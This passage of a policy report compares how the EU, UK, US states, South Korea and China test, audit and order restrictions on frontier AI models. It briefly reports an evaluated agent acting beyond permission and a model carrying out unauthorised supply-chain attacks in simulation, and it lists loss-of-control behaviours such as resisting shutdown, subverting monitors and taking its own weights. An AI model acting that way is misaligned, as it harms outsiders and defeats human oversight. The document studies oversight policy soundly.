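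Both unusual conditions mattered. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached a real person, and the filters, if active, might have stopped it earlier. The institute cautioned that the public does not get frontier models in this form. The incident is therefore evidence of what a model may do if its safeguards fail or someone removes them, but not of how often a customer would see such behaviour.

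In September, UK AISI used simulations to test whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It found that Astra did this without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

That result compares models in a simulation and does not show how often Astra attacks other companies' software in ordinary use. The simulation protected outsiders, but a model that recognises a simulation may act differently in the real world, a doubt that did not arise in July. Testing with the filters on measures the product that customers use, while testing with them off measures the underlying model, so a government that wants to assess both has to run both tests.

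UK AISI needed the developers' cooperation to switch off their filters. The Commission could demand similar conditions under Article 2, because a filter that stops an agent halfway through a task could count as a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation. If it did, it would also take on the risks of testing under them. A tester that has told the developer to stop logging needs monitoring at least as good as UK AISI's own, which caught the agent in July.

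### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI announced its current agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards. Some of the testing happens in classified facilities.

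Voluntary access can therefore be deep, but the public can't easily tell whether a developer has narrowed or ended it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that CAISI would keep evaluating models but might not be able to publish its findings.

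The centre's independence is also in doubt. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the centre describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

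On 2 June 2026, President Trump created a second route for testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

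The 30 days come before release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer planned a partner preview for 1 October and a public launch for 1 November, officials could start testing on 1 September. They would have more time to warn the company about a flaw, but the version they tested might change before most customers could use it.

The administration has not published the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at White House meetings in August, reported that it covers only closed models and leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. The framework also calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses the models. These logs would help catch a leak by an insider, whereas the EU rule on disabling logs stops a developer from watching the tests.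 A well-run evaluation could need both, with the government logging its own staff's access and keeping those logs from the developer.

Because the framework focuses on cyber abilities, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the framework could miss risks if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

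The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Some critics doubt that participation is voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved.

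The timing makes the critics' case plausible but does not prove that fear of similar treatment caused OpenAI's decision. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes a White House official as saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Still, a company that has just watched officials force a competitor's product off the market has a strong reason to agree to a request.

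### Compulsory access under the Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure AI Act in July 2026, seven weeks after the executive order. The bill would replace the invitation with a legal duty. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that developers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, including access to the weights, configuration files, runtimes (the software that runs the model) and software libraries needed to operate the model.

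With this package, the NSA could run the model on its own computers, retrain it and test it without the developer watching. It would be less able to find out how the company built the model or what the company's staff had already noticed. The bill's list covers what someone needs to operate the model, which does not obviously include training data, internal test results or the systems that monitor customers. Article 2 of the EU regulation is broader because it can cover anything available to employees.

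The bill gives the NSA no power to block a release, even if the tests reveal a serious danger. The agency would share guidance, and the developer could choose whether to follow it. The developer also would not have to wait for the tests to finish. If the NSA needed 40 days to study a model, the company could lawfully start selling it after 21 days. King & Spalding also finds no procedure for settling disagreements about the results.

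The penalty is likewise for denying access. The Attorney General would have to notify the developer and give it seven days to comply before taking action. After that, the minimum fine of $100,000 a day would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though the bill sets no maximum.

| Arrangement | When testing happens | Access | If the developer refuses | If the test reveals a serious danger |
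|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92, EU AI Act | When either legal ground applies; no fixed point before release | Up to everything employees have | Fine | Commission can use separate powers to restrict the model |
| CAISI agreements | Before or after release, by agreement | Negotiated; can include versions with weaker safeguards | No penalty under the agreements | CAISI has no power to block release |
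| UK AISI testing | Before or after release, by agreement | Negotiated; can include disabling filters | No penalty | UK AISI has no power to block release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Set out in an unpublished framework | No penalty in the order | The order creates no power to block release |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | At least 21 days before release | Weights and the software needed to run the model | At least $100,000 a day after notice | NSA offers guidance; developer decides whether to act |

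### What changes when access is compulsory

The clearest benefit of compulsory access is that it includes developers who would not volunteer for testing. Companies that agree to voluntary tests may well be the ones most confident about their results, while a developer with weak safeguards or a poor relationship with the government has more reason to stay away. Compulsory access also protects the companies that cooperate from a rival that skips testing to launch a few weeks earlier.

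Voluntary access to models can be as deep as compulsory access. CAISI receives models with reduced safeguards and UK AISI can switch filters off, both without a statute. The Secure AI Act would compel developers to provide a fixed package that might leave out useful internal records. A legal power helps most when officials and the developer disagree about how much access a test requires, because the developer no longer makes the final decision.

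It could also make cooperation harder. Engineers who know a model well can help testers set it up properly and point out results that look wrong, but if a test could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers may want to approve every answer. The EU's optional dialogue and its rules on performance and throughput are meant to address this problem, but the Commission has been able to enforce access only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

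A law can require developers to give the government access to their models without giving it the power to act on what it finds. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and her criticism applies to the Secure AI Act even though its tests would be mandatory. Such testing can still be useful, because a developer may not know about a flaw until the NSA finds it, and may then fix it to protect its customers or avoid a lawsuit. But it fails when the developer understands the danger and releases the model anyway.

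A statute can restrain officials as well as developers. Under Article 92, the Commission has to explain why it wants access, name the tools it needs and keep its request within the purpose of the evaluation. The American framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether a company that joined could also share its models with foreign governments. A developer may find it harder to refuse an informal request from the White House than a formal order from the Commission, and harder even to establish what it has agreed to.

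## Inspections and outside auditors

Testing a model reveals little about the company that runs it, such as what managers do when an engineer reports a problem. Officials in the EU, South Korea and China can inspect the company themselves, although mainly in connection with AI products and services on the market. American legislators have preferred to make developers hire private auditors, whose findings may reach the government in full, in part or not at all.

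### Market surveillance in the EU

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products sold in the EU, from toys to medical devices. The AI Act extends their work to AI systems and sets the strictest rules for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety component in a lift.

Their powers to inspect come mainly from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on product checks, which Article 74 of the AI Act applies to AI. Under Article 14 of that Regulation, member states must at least let their authorities:

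- demand documents, technical data and access to embedded software;
- start investigations on their own initiative;
- carry out unannounced on-site inspections;
- enter premises that a company uses for its business, to identify violations and collect evidence;
- acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.

Authorities can also exercise powers remotely, according to the European Commission's summary page, *Article 74*. This is useful for software because the evidence may be on a server in another country.

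Article 74, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers to give the authorities "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authorities need this for their work. An authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has first exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

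An authority that suspects a recruitment system of marking down women could examine the training data, then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the scores differed and the authority could not find the reason in the data, it could ask for the code.

These powers will have limited use for some time because inspectors will have few high-risk requirements to enforce. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

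The powers also apply to finished systems rather than to the models inside them. Under Article 75 of the Act as adopted (Springlex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, 2024), the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system based on a general-purpose model if the same company develops both. For a model on its own, the Commission has to rely on Articles 91 and 92, neither of which mentions entering a developer's offices.

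### Investigations in South Korea and China

Under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate only when it discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when someone reports one. These duties include labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and protecting people affected by "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems.

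The ministry can demand material from the company or send officials to investigate. If the officials need to confirm a violation, they can enter the company's offices and examine its books, documents and other items. South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, unless the warning might lead a company to destroy evidence.

An investigation can end in an order to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for ignoring that order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. That fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, which may worry more about what the officials find.

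China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services let the authorities inspect a service without suspecting a violation. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate and, on request, to explain the source, size and type of their training data, how workers labelled it and how their algorithms operate. Providers must also supply technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, but the article sets no rules on notice, entry to premises or the length of an inspection.

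The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company only develops or uses internally. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so an inspector may be looking for political content as well as safety problems. With access this broad, the authority can learn a great deal about a model for any purpose.

The inspection power in the AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. After an order, it would let US officials visit a data centre to confirm that a system was off, but not to find out whether the system was dangerous.

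### Annual audits in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes SB 315's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Another law firm, Akerman, observes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own safety framework.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the law. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, the accuracy of statements about catastrophic risk and the summaries of risk from internal use. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so the auditor does not directly check compliance with it. But the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and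 the auditor can check whether staff follow that procedure.

The Illinois legislation entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It does not expressly mention staff interviews or access to computer systems. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect valuable secrets, but an auditor without notes may later struggle to defend a critical finding.

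In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The law sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both are entitled only to a redacted version, even if they ask to see the report. The developer chooses the redactions, within the permitted grounds, and the audit provisions include no procedure for challenging them.

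If the auditor found that a company had skipped a promised test of its model's hacking skills, officials should learn about the broken promise. The company might remove the technical details on cybersecurity grounds, leaving officials unsure how dangerous the model was. But the law exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" officials from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a subpoena.

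### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must demonstrate their expertise and submit their proposed methods. The agency must also decide how it will suspend or remove an IVO, considering problems such as conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

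SB 813 states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI model. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. The report does not have to include findings about any developer, so the state may learn nothing from it about the models the IVO examined.

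The original bill offered developers more in return for taking part. Under the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers now have less reason to seek an assessment, but the presumption would also have made a lenient examiner's certificate very valuable.

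The second law, AB 1405, makes auditors register with the state. From 1 January 2029, no unregistered person may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor mainly has to pay a fee and supply information, including its standard procedure. Registration does not mean that the state endorses the auditor, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

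The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must describe any deficiencies and any gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. AB 1405 does not require anyone to send the report to the state. If the agency receives a complaint, it can obtain the information it needs to investigate the auditor, and it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the matter to the attorney general.

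### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that had $400 million in revenue last year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois law. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, SB 315, among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets, so the federal audit could replace the state one.

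Federal auditors would have access to documents, records, staff and systems. It is less clear whether the government would receive the full audit report. Under the audit provision, the developer must send officials a redacted report, and officials who ask to see the report can see only a redacted version. But under the bill's general rule on redactions, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would get the full version. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and it would help if Congress clarified them when it rewrites the bill.

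The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same 36 months, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. While a compliance auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises, an IVO would have to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally.

The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "good enough" as a comparison. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In rough terms:

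probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so a model with expected benefits of $1 billion would pass. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were five times higher. On this reading, the more useful a model is, the more danger the standard allows. The IVO would also have to estimate economic benefits, which a safety tester may know little about and the developer has an incentive to be optimistic about.

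The Under Secretary would license IVOs under regulations due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Applicants would have to submit their methods, their staff's qualifications and their procedure for making developers correct problems. An IVO would have access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security restrictions on that access, and the IVO would have to report any that materially limited its work.

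The reporting procedure has four steps:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

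The first step differs most from Illinois, because the developer cannot edit the report before the government sees it. If an official thinks the public version hides too much, the Under Secretary can review the redactions. The IVO must send a supplementary report within seven days if it finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, for instance because a model has gained a new ability.

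An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that one exists. An IVO that spent three weeks investigating a worrying result before reaching that conclusion could still meet the deadline. The referral does not by itself stop the model. The bill does not specify what the referral must contain, although officials could demand the supporting material.

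### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, some of the largest developers promised outside scrutiny without waiting for legislation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who assess its work from within, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

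An evaluator who works inside a company could follow a model from week to week and notice when a deadline leads staff to shorten a test, whereas an annual auditor might see only the finished paperwork. But a company that has only pledged to host evaluators can end the arrangement, and no law requires these evaluators to tell the government what they find. They may also lack state whistleblower protection. SB 315, for example, protects employees, and an evaluator employed by another organisation may not count as one.

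On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditor is closer to the one in Illinois than to an embedded evaluator, but the accord lacks Illinois law's duty to publish a report and its ban on fees that depend on the result.

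| Arrangement | Who must have an examiner | Who approves the examiner | What must reach the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 audit (Illinois) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | Nobody | Redacted report |
| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | Government Operations Agency designates it | Yearly report on the examiner's methods, governance and funding |
| AB 1405 (California) | Nobody; auditors must register from 2029 | Government Operations Agency registers it | Registration details; the audit report goes to the company |
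| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Frontier developers above $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Nobody | Redacted report, and possibly the full one |
| FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) | Frontier developers above $5 billion in revenue with at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Under Secretary licenses it | Full report at least every six months; referral of an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours |
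| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by pledge | No public authority | Nothing required by law |
| White House accord | The six signatories, by pledge | No public authority | Nothing required by law |

### Examiners chosen and paid by developers

Under all the American laws and bills, the developer chooses and pays its examiner. A strict examiner may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and may expect this without being told.

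Another industry provides good evidence that the problem is real. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. However, pollution is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so repeating an AI assessment might not show as clearly whether the first one was accurate.

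None of the AI laws adopts random assignment or central payment of auditors. Illinois forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It does not require auditor rotation or a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a developer.

AB 1405 covers individual auditors' conflicts of interest more fully. Auditors cannot assess their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. Someone who worked for the company in a role material to the audit cannot join the audit team for 12 months after leaving. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept an offer as soon as it is over. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

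The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring an IVO to prove its independence from the whole AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if it lost that independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended corrections. This gives the IVO a reason to be strict even with a client it wants to keep. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce the first one's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat did.

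But only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an IVO. An organisation that served two of them might get half its income from each, and would probably struggle to be independent of the industry. The bill leaves the detailed conflict rules to the Under Secretary and does not cap the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client.

An IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to attract firms that could never insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster. But it also removes the threat of a negligence claim, and the section on IVOs sets no fine for filing a false report. The Under Secretary would therefore have to discipline IVOs mainly through their licences, and may hesitate to revoke one if few replacements exist.

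A shortage of auditors is likely, at least at first. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier AB 1405. The FRONTIER Act would allow for a shortage by delaying the duty to retain an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on clients, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified.

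Stricter conflict rules make the shortage worse, because many people with the right skills have worked for the developers or soon will. People can also change jobs quickly. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.

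The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work, so a large accounting firm could handle the records and hire a small group of experts to test the model. The same conflict-of-interest rules would apply to the subcontractor, and the IVO would remain responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

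The objection applies most strongly to the Illinois audit, where the developer selects an unlicensed examiner and redacts the report before the state sees it. A licensed IVO that reports directly to the government would be harder to influence, but the Under Secretary would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak assessment.

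## Orders to restrict, suspend or withdraw a model

When an IVO refers a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must decide whether to stop the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar choice, and the European Commission already has one under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The three differ most in what must happen before officials can act.

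### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, but the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident.

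Read literally, the text requires only the risk to be imminent, so the Secretary could arguably act at once against a model that could help someone release a pathogen next year, because the risk exists today. The developer would reply that on this reading every foreseeable risk is a present one, which would make the word "imminent" redundant. A court could reasonably accept either argument, and Congress could settle the matter in the rewrite by specifying how soon the harm must be likely.

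The bill does not count the value of shares as property, so a cyberattack that cost a bank $200 million in repairs and cut its market value by $5 billion would fall short of the $1 billion damage threshold.

The Secretary has to start with a provisional order and can follow it with a final one:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This does not require a full finding or a technical assessment.
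2. The developer gets notice, a chance to correct the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first, but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to correct the problem.
3. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
4. Within 10 days of receiving the order, the developer can apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and reach a decision.
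5. The Secretary can issue a final order, with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It lasts for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts.

These deadlines also constrain the government. If the developer applies for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. An earlier decision brings the expiry date forward, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. Once the provisional order has lapsed, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and can issue another provisional order only on new facts.

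At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information it is based on. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". It lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer and make the final decision, so the official who issued the order judges whether it was justified.

The developer generally cannot go to court until there is a final order. If the Secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and then expire, the developer might never be able to bring an ordinary court challenge, although it could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. For a model that earns $600 million a year, 45 days offline would cost about $74 million in revenue.

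The federal district court in Washington, D.C., must set a schedule within 10 days of receiving a challenge to a final order. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges review whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and lawful, rather than deciding for themselves how dangerous the model is.

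#### What an order can cover

An order can apply to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, and it can depend on safeguards. For example, the Secretary could let staff keep testing a model, but only on computers with no internet connection, or let existing customers use it while blocking new ones.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the risk. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed. A developer that thinks either has happened can apply to have the order lifted and should get an answer within 14 days.

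The developer could not avoid an order by relaunching the model under another name. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, the order would also cover versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, a common way of copying one model's abilities into another.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone who knows about the order and helps them break it. A cloud company that knowingly kept a suspended model running for the developer could therefore be liable. Someone with no connection to the developer who was running published weights they had already downloaded probably could not be held liable, which makes the power much weaker against open models.

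For wilful violations, the bill sets a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives managers a personal reason to obey even if their company could afford the daily civil penalty. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, and the developer could not use that case to challenge the validity of a final order.

The bill constrains the government in other ways. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this type of risk, the department must apply them before making the full finding, though a department that publishes no methods avoids this step. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, for example.

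### Emergency orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A system's capability alone would not justify an order under the bill's text, although Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the bill as covering systems that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm".

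Suppose a laboratory test showed that a model could design a dangerous pathogen, but the model had not yet caused any harm. The Secretary of Commerce could consider an order under the FRONTIER Act, because that bill covers possible future harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not, because no covered incident would have occurred.

On the other hand, the AI Kill Switch Act covers some incidents that look minor. Besides resistance to shutdown and concealment, it covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives gives four examples:

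- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting;
- altering its operational rules or safety restrictions without permission;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these requires an injury or financial loss. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It can require any step that the company must already have the technical means to take, from suspending one account to a full shutdown.

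A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the model did). It must also warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model later, and the company should not be able to use a shutdown order to destroy evidence.

Under this bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider. If the department has not answered after five days, the request counts as refused and the order stays in place, though the company at least knows the review is over. Under the FRONTIER Act, a delay by the Secretary of Commerce would eventually end the order.

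The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill does not explicitly require the company to finish the department's own process first, so the company could try to go to court within days. A developer under the FRONTIER Act might have to wait more than a month.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to state what the company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary must explain the determination in a report to Congress, but the bill gives no deadline for the report and does not require a written explanation to the company. An order based on one brief incident could in theory still be in force a year later, and the company would then have to rely on the department to lift it or on a court to find it disproportionate.

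Before fining a company for defying an order, the department must give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The department must also consider how serious and deliberate the violation was and whether the company tried to comply. A trivial violation or one caused by a technical defect, such as missing one server while shutting down thousands, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

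### Requests and interim measures in the EU

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with certain duties, such as keeping technical documentation; reduce a systemic risk; or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also applies to customers who already have it. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine under Article 101.

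The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the condition is looser for the most drastic measures. Article 93 requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality would make it hard to withdraw a model on weak evidence or when a smaller change would work.

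The European Commission can start a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to fix the problem, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Under rules it adopted in July 2026, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks those commitments or the systemic risk changes significantly.

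Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission normally has to give a provider at least 10 working days to respond before imposing a measure. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. A provider usually has two months to ask the EU courts to annul the measure, which remains in force unless a judge suspends it.

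The July rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, add a faster option. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. It can, for instance, prevent a model from being made available on the market. It needs two things:

- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects;
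- a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

The second condition makes interim measures harder to obtain in one respect than an ordinary Article 93 request to restrict or withdraw a model, which does not require a breach. The Regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures.

#### Whether the Commission could create the interim power

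The European Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act. The Commission itself wrote the Implementing Regulation, under two of the Act's provisions. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) lets it set arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that could end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures.

A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not amend or supplement it. The provider could also point to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in which legislators gave the Commission the power to order interim measures and required each order to have a set duration. The AI Act has no equivalent article.

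The Commission could answer by citing *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The regulation at issue let the Commission order companies to end an infringement but did not mention interim measures. The Court of Justice held that the power to make a final decision included the power to take urgent measures indispensable for making that decision effective. The AI Act already lets the Commission restrict a model, so the Commission could argue that Article 5(3) only describes how to do so quickly.

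That argument is plausible for an order that does what Article 93 already allows, such as keeping a model off the market for a few weeks. It is less convincing for other measures, because the word "including" in Article 5(3) leaves the list of measures open. Penalties are a further problem, because Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures under the Implementing Regulation.

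In an emergency, the Commission would be safer using Article 93 directly and relying on the urgency exception to skip the 10-day wait. It could then fine a provider that refused to comply, without first having to defend Article 5(3) in court.

### One incident under the three laws

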